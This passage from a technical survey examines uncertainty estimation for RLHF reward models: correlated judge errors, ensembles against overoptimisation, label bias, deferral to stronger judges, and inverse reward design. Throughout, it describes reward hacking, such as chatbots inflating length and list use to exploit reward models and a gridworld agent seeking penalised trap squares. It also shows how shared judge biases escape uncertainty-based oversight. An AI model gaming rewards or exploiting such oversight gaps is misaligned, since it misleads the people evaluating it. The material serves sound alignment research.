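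Agreement among the models was weak evidence that they were right. On MNLI, all nine gave the same answer to 319 items, and that answer was wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). Kohli calculates that this rate would have been about 0.02% if the models had been independent. On another 22 items, every model was wrong, but they split between the two wrong answers.

Using models from different companies did not solve the problem. Errors were only slightly more correlated between two models from the same family than between two from different families, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation. Among better ways of combining the votes, the best stable method closed only about 11% of the gap on one dataset and less on the others, even though some of the methods could use correct answers to set their weights.

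Models could err on the same questions just because some questions are hard. To test this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. The average correlation dropped from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty as measured by human disagreement explains little of the correlation. Items could still be hard for models for reasons that don't affect people.

A more serious limitation is that Kohli's method uses the crowd's answers as the standard, so a mistake shared by most people counts as the correct answer. Some of the models' 29 unanimous "errors" may therefore be cases in which the crowd was wrong. The same problem affects Kohli's finding that human panels are about twice as independent as the models. Kohli simulated those panels by drawing ten labels at random from the same crowd's answers, so an error shared by most people could not count against them.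 RewardBench is better evidence because it has fixed correct answers, and the models' errors were even more correlated there. The models tested are no longer the strongest available, so a panel of current models might give different figures.

Afrin and Shihab measured the same quantity for reward models that give numerical scores. Their largest panel in this audit, four models from three families, was equivalent to 1.56 independent judges on answers from one small language model and 1.49 on answers from another.

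Afrin and Shihab measured the judges' errors against another reward model, which they had kept out of the panel and which makes errors of its own. If those errors are independent of the panel's, they look like an error that all the judges share, because the researchers subtract the same wrong number from every judge's score. Four fully independent judges, measured against a standard as noisy as each of them, would appear equivalent to only 1.6 independent judges. A standard that shares the panel's biases would instead hide them and make the judges look more independent than they are. The figure of 1.5 is therefore rough. When Afrin and Shihab compared two such reward models from different families, the models' scores had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended questions.

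Even a panel equivalent to 1.5 judges had some benefit. When the researchers used it to choose the best of 32 answers, the panel overrated its chosen answer by 33% less than a single judge did for one language model and 46% less for the other. The quality lost by not choosing the best available answer fell by only 10% and 16%. The single judge was always the same model, so part of the difference may come from which judges were on the panel rather than how many there were.

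The mathematics test in the previous section avoided both problems, because the correct answers were known and the researchers tried every combination of the five judges. The full panel chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. Averaging helps about as much as one would expect if the judges share most of their error.

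Some developers go further and discard the cases on which judges disagree. *Judging the Judges* (2026) studies this approach for training language models and warns that discarding these cases does not remove biases the judges share. The approach may also discard a case in which one judge correctly notices a safety problem that the others missed.

### Two early studies of reward-model ensembles

In 2023, two groups tested whether ensembles could prevent overoptimisation. They reached different conclusions, perhaps partly because their labels came from different sources.

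In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used labels from a "gold" reward model instead of collecting new human labels. The gold model had 7 billion parameters, and other researchers had trained it on human preferences. It labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and Coste and colleagues trained much smaller reward models on those labels. They also made a second version of the dataset, in which they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five of the smaller models, which differed only in their random seeds.

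They compared three ways of turning five scores into one:

- the average score
- the lowest score
- the average score minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five

They first used these scores to pick the best of up to 12,500 answers. With the lowest score or the variance penalty, they saw no overoptimisation, with or without flipped labels. The plain average led to overoptimisation when some labels were flipped. When they then trained a chatbot against the scores, the two cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small penalty for departing from the chatbot's original behaviour. Without an ensemble, that penalty had to be twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the quality of the final answers.

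The disagreement among the five members explains why the penalty worked. When the chatbot trained on the average score, the variance grew by a factor of two and a half to three, so the chatbot was moving toward answers that some members overrated and others did not. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance grew by only about 20%. In the formula, u accounted for much of the exploitable error.

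Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used preferences from human raters for two of their three tasks, writing summaries and answering as a helpful assistant. For the third, they trained reward models to judge whether a summary was consistent with its source. A reward model is usually pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text before it learns from preferences. To make their ensembles more diverse, they pretrained five models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each one on the labels five times, which produced 25 reward models for each task and size.

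The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they diverged once the researchers started to optimise. When two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time. An ensemble with varied pretraining was more useful than one that varied only in the later training. On the summary task, a larger reward model scored the summaries chosen by the varied ensemble above ordinary ones 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for the less varied ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model.

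But even the varied ensembles had errors in common. After training against one of them, the assistant wrote about 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries became twice as long, and a measure of copying from the source text also doubled. Training against individual members of the ensemble caused similar changes, so their disagreement offered little protection against these errors.

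In the consistency task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers. This may have happened without any mistake by the reward models, because a short, vague summary is less likely to contradict its source. The labels could be perfectly accurate about consistency and still not measure whether the summary is good.

### How the source of the labels could matter

In Coste and colleagues' experiment, the gold model both provided the labels and judged the results, so any bias it had learned from human raters counted as part of the true objective. The label bias b was therefore zero except for the effect of the random flips, which leave the ranking of answers intact. Apart from that noise, the only errors came from imperfect learning, which an ensemble can at least partly detect. The study shows that ensembles can greatly reduce overoptimisation in that situation, but it could not have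 shown whether they help with label bias.

Real raters can introduce such a bias, which could partly explain why ensembles did worse in Eisenstein and colleagues' study. But the study's main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same human labels, so it would probably have rewarded any bias in them. Its scores still fell in some experiments as training continued, and errors in learning explain those declines better than label bias does.

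The researchers also evaluated the outputs with PaLM 2, a separate language model that had not been trained on these preference labels, and found more overoptimisation than with the first evaluator. Label bias would produce that pattern, but so would learning errors shared by the two sizes of reward model, and PaLM 2 has its own biases. The two studies also used different language models and datasets, and Eisenstein and colleagues trained for longer at each setting. The source of the labels may account for part of the difference between their results, but these two studies are not enough to tell how much.

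The researchers could have isolated the effect in the first experiment by mislabeling every pair in which the better answer was the shorter one, instead of flipping labels at random. By the argument above, the five reward models should then have learned this consistent pattern and agreed about it, so a penalty on their variance would have done almost nothing to stop the chatbot from writing longer answers.

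### Agreement far from the data

Eisenstein and colleagues instead suggest that the errors are shared because training pushes the chatbot toward answers unlike any in the preference data, and all the reward models extrapolate to these answers in the same wrong way.

Suppose most summaries in the data have around 120 characters, and raters prefer slightly longer ones within the usual range. Five reward models might learn that every ten extra characters add between 0.19 and 0.21 to the score. If they all extend this trend linearly, they will predict that a 240-character summary scores between 2.28 and 2.52 points higher than an average one. Their predictions nearly agree, although no rater has seen a summary that long, and raters might well find it tedious. Disagreement is a good guide to missing data only if the models extrapolate differently, and networks with the same design and training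 data may not.

This problem differs from label bias, although disagreement is low in both cases. The reward models in the example learned the labels correctly but made errors on very long summaries, which had no labels. Having raters judge some of those summaries would correct the errors. With label bias, the labels themselves are wrong, so the reward models make errors even where labels are plentiful, and more labels from the same raters would make the models more confident in those errors.

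A better uncertainty estimate could also solve the first problem but not the second. The variance of a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel returns to its prior level far from the data, so it would be high for a summary twice the usual length. Eisenstein and colleagues call for methods that account for distance from the data. Such a method would still give low uncertainty estimates where the company has tens of thousands of grades, just as an ensemble does.

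In their data, roughly 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used lists. The labels therefore show no obvious preference for lists, which supports the extrapolation account but doesn't prove it, because raters might have liked the format while the answers that used it were worse in other ways. The evidence on length and copying is less clear. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones and copied slightly more, so training may have amplified a tendency already in the labels. That tendency could be a bias or a reasonable preference that no longer makes sense when summaries are twice as long.

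Showing the new outputs to the original raters can separate the two problems. If the raters dislike the long summaries, the reward models extrapolated badly. If they like them, the reward models predicted the raters correctly, but the raters may still be wrong.

### Current methods for reward models

Newer methods mostly reduce the computation needed to estimate uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compares four of them. Two are ensembles whose members share one pretrained language model. In one ensemble, the members differ in small networks added on top of the model, and in the other, they differ in small adjustments throughout its layers. The third method, Monte Carlo dropout, repeats a prediction while switching off random parts of the model and measures how much the result varies. The fourth applies Bayesian linear regression to the language model's internal representation of each answer.

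No method was consistently best. The size of the underlying language model and its earlier training mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that leave the language model unchanged worked much better when it had already been trained as a reward model, here on about 26 million preference pairs. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to their overconfidence.

Starting from such a model is sensible for predicting preferences, but it conflicts with the goal of diversity because every ensemble member inherits what the model learned from those 26 million labels, including any bias. Eisenstein and colleagues had found that members were too similar even when they shared only their pretraining on ordinary text.

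The Bayesian method, which scored highest in most settings, shows especially clearly how little an uncertainty estimate can depend on what raters think. Let z be the language model's representation of an answer, in the form of a list of numbers. The method's uncertainty about the answer's score is

u = √(zᵀH⁻¹z)

with

H = λI + sum of (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over all labeled pairs, z⁺ and z⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a constant that the engineers choose. If raters had preferred the other answer in a pair, z⁺ and z⁻ would be swapped, which would reverse the sign of both factors in the product and leave H unchanged. For a given λ and language model, the uncertainty would therefore be identical if raters had made the opposite choice in every pair, even though the predicted scores would be reversed. As with the Gaussian process,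 the estimate depends on which answers raters compared, not on which they preferred.

*RewardUQ* judges each method by how often it is confidently right or confidently wrong about which answer is labeled as better, and by whether its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies. Most of its tests use RewardBench, whose labels do not come from the raters or models that labeled the training data. A confident error there could therefore come from bias in the training labels or from poor generalisation, and the scores do not separate the two. The paper deliberately does not test what happens when a chatbot trains against these estimates.

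## What goes wrong when a system uses this uncertainty to choose actions or questions?

Engineers mostly use uncertainty estimates to penalize options the system is unsure about, collect labels where uncertainty is high, and hand uncertain cases to a person. In all three uses, a case with low uncertainty gets no extra caution or scrutiny, which is dangerous if its labels are plentiful but biased.

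Suppose a system must choose between options A and B. The noise in each label has a standard deviation of 1 and the priors are flat, so the estimate for each option is its average label, with a standard deviation of 1/√n after n labels. With average luck, the numbers are:

| Option | True value | Label bias | Labels | Estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +1 | 100 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
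| B | 0.8 | 0 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

B is the better option, but A's estimate is 0.2 higher. A cautious engineer might penalize uncertainty by subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate, which leaves A with 0.9 and B with 0.3 and widens A's lead to 0.6. B's estimate comes from only four labels, so it varies a lot and is sometimes higher than A's. Over many repetitions, the system would choose A 65% of the time without the penalty and 88% of the time with it.

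The engineer could also collect more labels and use them where they are most informative. With this much noise, one more label provides an expected ½ ln(1 + sd²) of information, where sd is the option's current standard deviation. That is about 0.005 for A and 0.11 for B, so the new labels go to B. By the time B also has 100 labels, the system chooses A 92% of the time, even without a penalty. Although the new labels are unbiased and describe the better option, they make the wrong choice more likely because they reduce the random error that sometimes put B ahead. Asking the same labeler about A would not help either, since A's average would stay near 1.0.

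Finally, suppose the engineer sends any option with a standard deviation above 0.3 to an expert who can determine its true value. The expert receives B and correctly reports 0.8. The system still estimates A at about 1.0, and it now chooses A 98% of the time. If the expert had evaluated A instead, the system would almost always have chosen B.

### When a penalty helps

Penalizing uncertainty helps prevent a system from choosing options that look good only by chance, a problem that gets worse as the number of options grows. Suppose the labels are unbiased and the system must choose between one good option, with a true value of 0.8 and 100 labels, and a hundred bad ones, each with a true value of 0 and four labels. The highest estimate among the bad options will typically be about 1.25. Without a penalty, the system picks a bad option 99% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation from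 each estimate reduces this to 56%, and subtracting two reduces it to 8%.

Training a chatbot against a reward model similarly searches through a huge number of possible answers, many unlike anything raters have seen. This is why the penalties Coste and colleagues tested could work so well when the errors came from imperfect learning.

Label bias changes the result in a way that depends on which option has more labels. In the next table, A always has a true value of 0 and a bias of +1, while B has a true value of 0.8 and no bias:

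| Labels for A | Labels for B | Chance of choosing A, no penalty | Chance of choosing A, minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 65% | 35% |
| 100 | 100 | 92% | 92% |
| 100 | 4 | 65% | 88% |

Penalizing uncertainty helps if the overrated option is also the more uncertain one, whether noise or bias caused the overestimate. It has no effect on the choice if the two options are equally uncertain or differ too little in uncertainty to change their order. It makes the choice worse if the overrated option has more labels and is therefore less uncertain. An engineer who sees only the estimates and standard deviations can't tell a harmful penalty from a helpful one, because a well-labeled option with a high estimate may actually be good.

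Making the penalty stronger is not a solution. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a penalty by imagining an adversary who may replace the posterior for an answer's reward with a less favorable distribution. The adversary pays a cost that rises with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. If the posterior is normal, the worst case is

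penalized score = mean − (β/2) × variance

where β is the strength of optimisation, as in the earlier discussion of sycophancy. (The paper ties the adversary's cost to β for simplicity, and notes that the two could differ.) For an ensemble, the general version of the formula gives the average score when β is close to zero and the lowest score when β is very large, so it connects the three rules that Coste and colleagues compared.

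The adversary can lower a score only slightly where the posterior is narrow. β would have to be 200 to remove the one point by which A is overrated, and at that value the penalty would also take 25 points off B. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the penalized score is only as informative as the posterior it is based on.

They also show that a different, fully Bayesian derivation reverses the sign and adds a bonus for uncertainty. With β = 2, the bonus would raise A's score to 1.01 and B's to 1.05, so the system would correctly choose B. But the bonus is not a good reason to choose B, and it would make the hundred bad options look even better.

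### Dividing by the variance

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) argue in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* that subtracting a penalty is the wrong way to use the variance. They define risk as the probability that optimisation leaves a system no better than at the start, judged by the true reward. In their opening example, the worst of three options has the highest estimated reward but the greatest uncertainty. Optimisation makes the system worse 39% of the time when it ignores the variance, compared with 0.15% when it accounts for it.

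Their method replaces each reward r with

(r − c)/σ²

where σ² is the variance of that reward and c is an average reward that gives more weight to the more certain estimates. The system then shifts toward answers with positive scores and away from those with negative ones, and it moves less where the reward is uncertain. They prove that, for small enough changes, this direction has the lowest possible risk among a broad class of updates. The version they use for language models gives up the exact guarantee, because the ideal one is impractical for long texts.

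In simulations with 50 to 1,000 options, the ideal method had a risk of 5% to 7%, compared with 16% to 19% for optimisation that ignored uncertainty. Subtracting a tenth of the variance made little difference, but subtracting all of it raised the risk to 20% to 33%. An option's variance in these simulations was unrelated to its quality, so the larger penalty mostly pushed the system away from options that were as good as any others.

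The researchers then trained language models against one reward model at a time, using the other members of a twenty-model ensemble to estimate the variance. They measured how often the result was no better than the original model, at five limits on how far training could move it:

| Language model | Ordinary reward | Minus a tenth of the variance | Divided by the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 16% to 38% | 16% to 37% | 15% to 25% |
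| Qwen2.5-7B | 28% to 64% | 27% to 62% | 5% to 7% |

This is a large improvement for Qwen. It persisted with smaller ensembles, although the risk rose to 14–22% with five members.

The method depends on good variance estimates. It offered no advantage in a simulation where every option had the same variance. Estimating the variances from only three ensemble members gave a risk of 5.2%, compared with 3.4% for ignoring uncertainty and 0.8% for using the exact variances. Hahami and colleagues calculate that even with five members, a variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71%.

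Reward models can also disagree in ways that do not affect which answer is chosen. In a separate ensemble of ten reward models, Banerjee and colleagues found that the scores of preferred answers to reasoning questions had an average variance of 4.71, while the difference between the scores of preferred and rejected answers had a variance of only 0.09. Most of the disagreement was therefore about the overall level of the scores for each question. Penalizing this disagreement would lower both answers' scores by a similar amount and leave their order unchanged.

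None of these tests contained systematic label bias that the evaluation could detect. The theory and simulations both assume that the estimated reward follows a normal distribution centered on the true reward, so b is zero by construction. In the language-model tests, the ensemble learned from 9,691 human preferences collected for the AlpacaFarm project, and the "true" reward was the project's own reward model of human preferences. These tests could therefore reveal mistakes that all twenty models made in learning but, as in Coste and colleagues' experiment, not a bias shared by the human raters.

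Dividing by the variance offers no protection when there are only two options, A and B. The only possible change is to shift probability from one to the other, and the method shifts it toward the option with the higher estimate, as ordinary optimisation does.

### Discounting rewards when annotators disagree

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* rests on the assumption, mentioned earlier, that some function of the uncertainty bounds the reward's misspecification. With the settings in its main experiments, the formula is

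discounted score = estimate/(1 + m + h)

where m is the standard deviation among five learned estimates of an action's value and h is the standard deviation among three simulated annotators.

The assumption fails for option A, as it did for the confident wrong answer. If annotators' labels for both options have a standard deviation of 1, the formula gives A a score of 1/2.1 = 0.48 and B a score of 0.8/2.5 = 0.32. A's score was 25% higher than B's before the discount and is 49% higher after it.

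The main tests use a simulated agent that moves around a grid. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1 for each step. It also earns 4 points for entering certain "trap" squares, although the true objective penalizes them. On the largest grid, an ordinary learning agent entered traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 episodes. The discounting agent entered them 274 times, or 94% fewer.

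On the smallest grid, the researcher also removed parts of the method one at a time. The full method reduced trap visits from about 16 per episode to almost none. Using only ensemble disagreement reduced them to 4, and using only annotator disagreement reduced them to 9. When the method measured both kinds of disagreement but didn't discount the reward, there were still 13.5 visits, so the benefit came from using the estimates to discount the reward.

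The discounting agent avoided traps, however, but still did the task poorly. On the largest grid, it earned an average of 1.23 points per episode, while the shortest route to the goal would have earned more than 8. On the smallest grid, its true return was −4.0, exactly the penalty for taking forty steps without reaching the goal. Its observed return there was 9.1, which looks more like a quick trip to the goal, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy.

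The reward in these tests was systematically wrong, but the annotators were designed to disagree about traps, so the uncertainty was high exactly where the reward was wrong. This is true of both descriptions of the annotators in the paper. According to the main text, one annotator consistently found the traps moderately attractive and another rated them erratically. The appendix instead describes three annotators who are right on average, one of whom is five times as noisy in traps as elsewhere.

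A test of label bias would have needed annotators who all overrated the traps by the same amount. The paper also tests random annotation noise of up to 30%, which the method handles well, but this is a different problem from label bias. The paper's broader impact statement acknowledges that the method would preserve discriminatory preferences that appear consistently in the feedback.

### Choosing which labels to collect

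Active learning, which means choosing which examples to label instead of picking them at random, could save a lot of work. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that one person would need more than four years to make 100,000 comparisons of summaries at five minutes each. Other researchers had already tried similar methods on simulated robotics tasks and Atari games, and saved labels in about three quarters of them.

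Gleave and Irving tested whether this would work for reward models that judge summaries. They built ensembles by giving copies of one pretrained language model different final layers and different samples of the data. Each method chose 4,096 training comparisons from a pool of about 93,000 human comparisons. One method chose the comparisons with the least certain predicted outcome, another chose those on which the ensemble disagreed most, and a third relied on the predictions of a randomly chosen ensemble member. None was significantly better than random selection.

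To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained an "oracle" model on the full set of human comparisons and used its predictions to label data for new ensembles. They then compared each ensemble's uncertainty with its error in predicting the oracle. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. They suspected that the members were too similar because all of them came from one pretrained model. Because the oracle had learned from the same human raters, even a perfect correlation would not have shown that uncertainty tracks the raters' own mistakes.

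More recent results are mixed. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection in a method that trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They selected the prompts on which the model was most uncertain, then the answer pairs with the largest gap in the model's implied reward. Across several models of up to 7 billion parameters, they found no consistent advantage over random selection, although each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. The second step favors pairs with a clear predicted winner, so the experiment doesn't test selection by uncertainty alone.

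The choice of judge mattered more. When a weak reward model supplied the labels, some language models won over 90% of the comparisons it judged while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than ten points. Active selection did not reliably prevent this, but it helped one fragile model, Gemma-2B, which lost an average of 10 to 12 points under random selection with two of the judges and almost nothing under active selection. Individual runs varied widely around these averages, and some collapsed. Active selection can thus make training more stable even when it does not improve the labels.

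Other studies are more favorable to active learning. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports that active selection clearly beat random selection when uncertainty was estimated with deep ensembles or two other methods, but did not clearly beat it with dropout or the paper's own method. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), choosing uncertain comparisons from a public dataset of human preferences worked poorly at first but eventually almost matched the paper's own method.

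Both studies measure success by how well the model predicts preferences. A selection method that does better on this measure would therefore help the company's model learn the graders' habits, including their liking for a confident tone, from fewer grades.

Active learning could still reduce label bias indirectly. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which researchers collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries and trained a model that copied the opening sentences of articles. The researchers thought this happened because labelers were short of time and used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. If active learning had let them collect a tenth as many comparisons, they could have given labelers ten times as long for each one. This would help only if they used the extra time for more careful labeling rather than for more labels of the same kind.

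### Handing over uncertain cases

Deferral has an advantage over collecting more labels, because the case can go to someone who doesn't share the original labelers' bias. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) defer to a second AI model instead of a person. Their reward model compares two answers and estimates its epistemic uncertainty from how far the pair is from its training data. The system keeps the reward model's prediction unless the uncertainty exceeds a threshold, in which case a slower, more capable language model reasons about the pair and gives a verdict.

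On two benchmarks, the reward model was less accurate on pairs with higher uncertainty, and sending those pairs to the stronger judge improved accuracy more than sending the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The researchers ignored aleatoric uncertainty when deciding what to send, because a better judge can't do much about pairs on which people are divided.

A strong judge could correct some label bias too, but only in the pairs it receives. Xu and colleagues report that on the hard part of RM-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether a judge is misled by an answer's style, a leading reward model was right only 46.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, while the language model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time. They attribute such failures to limited training data. Where that is the cause, the reward model's uncertainty may well be high, and deferring to the stronger judge should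 help. But if raters consistently preferred a certain style and the data contain many examples of it, the reward model can be wrong with low uncertainty, and the pair is then never sent to the stronger judge.

Deferring uncertain cases to an expert can correct more errors than deferring random ones and still miss every biased case. Suppose the company's model grades 1,000 answers. It is uncertain about 100 of them and gets 30 of those wrong. It is confident about the other 900 and gets 90 of those wrong, all because the graders liked a confident tone. An expert would correct 30 errors by reviewing the 100 uncertain answers, compared with about 12 by reviewing 100 random ones, but all 90 biased grades would remain. Lowering the uncertainty threshold would send the expert more answers, but the kinds with the most labels, such as wrong answers in a confident tone, would be among the last sent.

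## Can a system be made uncertain about the true objective itself?

The company's model reports little uncertainty about wrong answers written in a confident tone because it doesn't represent the graders' bias. Adding the bias as a second unknown keeps the system uncertain about the true value however many grades it receives, but the amount of uncertainty depends on an assumption that can't be tested using the grades.

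### A prior for the bias

The earlier learner estimated the true value v of one answer from labels of the form v + b + e. Its model left out b, and it became certain of the wrong value. Suppose it now gives b a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation B, independent of v. As before, v has prior standard deviation t, and the noise e in each label has standard deviation s.

For a given v, the learner now expects the average label ȳ to follow a normal distribution around v with variance B² + s²/n. All n labels together therefore act like a single observation of v with that variance. Adding precisions as before gives

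variance = 1/(1/t² + 1/(B² + s²/n))

mean = ȳ × t²/(t² + B² + s²/n)

As n grows, s²/n vanishes but B² remains, so the variance falls only as far as

t²B²/(t² + B²)

With the earlier values (v = 0, b = 1, t = 2, s = 1) and B = 1, the posterior develops like this, again averaged over the noise:

| Labels | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.15 | −1.60 to 2.93 |
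| 10 | 0.78 | 0.93 | −1.04 to 2.60 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.96 to 2.56 |
| Unlimited | 0.80 | 0.89 | −0.95 to 2.55 |

Every interval contains the true value of 0. The last row matches the first row of the table for the learner without a bias term, when that learner had seen one label. In general, an unlimited number of biased labels gives exactly as much information as one unbiased observation whose noise has standard deviation B.

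With unlimited labels, the learner knows that v + b equals 1, but the labels don't determine how much of that sum is the answer's value, v, and how much is the graders' bias, b. The learner attributes 0.8 to value and 0.2 to bias because the prior variance of v is four times that of b.

A good result therefore depends on a good choice of B. With B = 0.1, unlimited labels give a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.10, so the learner is as confidently wrong as it would be with a hundred labels and no bias term. With B = 3, the standard deviation is 1.66, not much below the initial 2, so the learner has learned very little from the labels.

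More grades can't correct a wrong value of B. Suppose the company studies thousands of answers, each with its own value and bias, and finds that their average grades have a variance of 5. That variance fits t = 2 and B = 1, but it fits t = 1 and B = 2 equally well. The second pair would reduce the estimate in the example from 0.8 to 0.2 and leave the standard deviation at 0.89. To choose between the pairs, the company has to measure some of the biases by other means, such as looking answers up.

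The choice also depends on which options the model treats as prone to bias. In the previous section's choice between two options, subtracting one standard deviation from each estimate widened the overrated option's lead to 0.6. Allowing for a bias with B = 1 in both options cuts that lead to 0.31, but the system still chooses the wrong one. If the engineer knows that only the first kind of option is prone to bias and makes the allowance only for that kind, the scores become about 0.0 and 0.3, and the system chooses correctly.

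### How scientists model the errors of a simulator

Scientists run into the same problem when they fit a computer simulation to measurements in order to learn a physical quantity. In 2001, Kennedy and O'Hagan, in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed to write each measurement as

measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here η(x, θ) is the simulator's output under conditions x with unknown settings θ. The discrepancy δ(x) is the difference between reality and the simulator's output that remains at the best settings. Kennedy and O'Hagan gave δ a Gaussian process prior. The discrepancy has the same role as b in the learner's model, except that it can vary with the conditions.

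Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, tested this on an example simple enough to check. A machine turns effort x into work, ideally at a constant rate β, so that work = βx. The true rate is 0.65, but friction reduces the output to 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x). O'Hagan (2015), in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, gives the estimates of β from fitting a straight line with no discrepancy term, with posterior standard deviations in parentheses:

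| Measurements | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the last column, the true value is 5 standard deviations from the estimate with 11 measurements and 17 with 91.

When the researchers added the discrepancy term, the posterior for β became much wider and no longer got worse with more data, but it still missed the true value. Predictions of the machine's output improved as long as the effort stayed within the measured range. For any value of β, some discrepancy makes the model fit reality perfectly, so even unlimited measurements can determine only the sum of the model's output and the discrepancy, but not β itself.

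Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan recovered the true rate only with a realistic prior for the discrepancy. They used an engineer's knowledge that the loss from friction is zero when the machine is idle and grows as it works harder. The company might similarly assume that its graders are unbiased when grading answers in a neutral tone, and that a confident tone can only raise a grade. These assumptions would help a great deal if they were true, but somebody would have to know that they hold for the graders.

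Another solution, one of several listed in *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022), is to define the "true" setting as the one that brings the simulator closest to reality. This makes the answer unique, but for the simple machine the closest line has a slope of 0.565 over one range of effort and 0.529 over the other. An engineer cannot learn from either slope how efficient the machine would be without friction. The company would be using the same solution if it defined correctness as whatever best predicts the grades.

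Another approach is to estimate the size of the discrepancy by comparing several imperfect models. In *When precision exceeds fidelity*, Yantovski-Barth, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this for the black hole at the center of the galaxy NGC 4697. They inferred the black hole's mass from the motion of the surrounding gas, using at least 100,000 data values and five models of how the galaxy's stars are distributed. Within a single model, the statistical error was between 1% and 13%. The models' estimates differed by 20% to 26%, or 2 to 20 times the statistical error.

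The usual Bayesian way to combine models would have hidden most of this disagreement. It weights each model by how well it accounts for the data, and with so much data nearly all the weight goes to one model, even if that model is also wrong. The researchers gave the models equal weight instead.

Even so, the spread can't show an error that shifts all the models together. All five used the same simple formula for how the gas dims away from the center. When the researchers replaced it with a flexible map of the gas, they found that three of the models had overestimated the mass by 22% to 66% in the blurrier of two observations. They could correct this error because they had thought of it, but they did not test other shared assumptions, such as that the gas moves in circles within a thin disc. An engineer who set B from the spread among several graders would likewise leave out any bias the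 graders share.

### Treating the written objective as evidence

A reward function that an engineer writes by hand, instead of learning it from labels, is still a proxy, because it can omit things the engineer cares about. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) suggest that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one and take into account the situations the designer had in mind.

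Their designer, Alice, programs a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests it on maps made of dirt and grass and forgets that the real world might also contain lava. The method has four steps:

1. It describes any reward as a set of weights on features of the robot's path, such as the number of grass squares. Alice has the true weights w* in mind and writes down proxy weights w̃.
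2. It assumes that Alice chooses w̃ with a probability proportional to e^(kV), where V is the value, according to w*, of the behavior that w̃ produces on her test maps. The constant k measures her competence (the paper calls it β). If k is zero she chooses at random, and if k is very large she almost always chooses the best proxy for those maps.
3. It uses Bayes' rule to compute a posterior for w* from the w̃ she wrote. The exact calculation is impractical, because it compares her choice with every other reward she could have written and requires a plan for each one, so the researchers approximate it.
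4. It draws a sample of possible rewards from the posterior and chooses the path that does best under the worst of them.

Alice's test maps contain no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect V. Her choice of w̃ is equally probable whether she would hate lava or not care about it, so the posterior for that weight is the same as the prior. The robot is uncertain about lava because it has a model of what Alice could have noticed.

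The fourth step is necessary because a robot that maximises expected reward ignores how uncertain the reward is. Suppose the posterior gives a 5% chance that crossing the lava loses 100 points and a 95% chance that it loses nothing, while a detour loses 10. The expected loss from crossing is 5 points, so the robot would cross. If it planned for the worst case, it would take the detour.

The test maps in the experiments were 5% lava. In the harder version, the robot had no lava detector and saw each square only as 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The researchers fitted a reward to samples of dirt, grass and target squares, so its value for lava was arbitrary. A robot that treated this reward as the true objective often drove into the lava, while the robot that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. Both did worse when Alice defined the reward through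 a terrain classifier, which sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The same inference protected the robot from a misleading sensor. In this test, two sensors always agreed on the training maps, but one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. Alice's reward used only one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have produced the same behavior in training. The cautious robot therefore headed for a target that both sensors identified.

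The method makes a robot uncertain about what Alice never tested, but does little about what she tested and got wrong. In one of the paper's approximations, the robot works out how it would behave on the test maps under the written reward, then treats that behavior as if an expert had demonstrated it k times. The constant k thus has the same effect as the number of labels n in the learner without a bias term. If Alice wrongly believed that driving on grass did no harm, a robot with a large k would be confident of it too, since 30% of her test map was grass.

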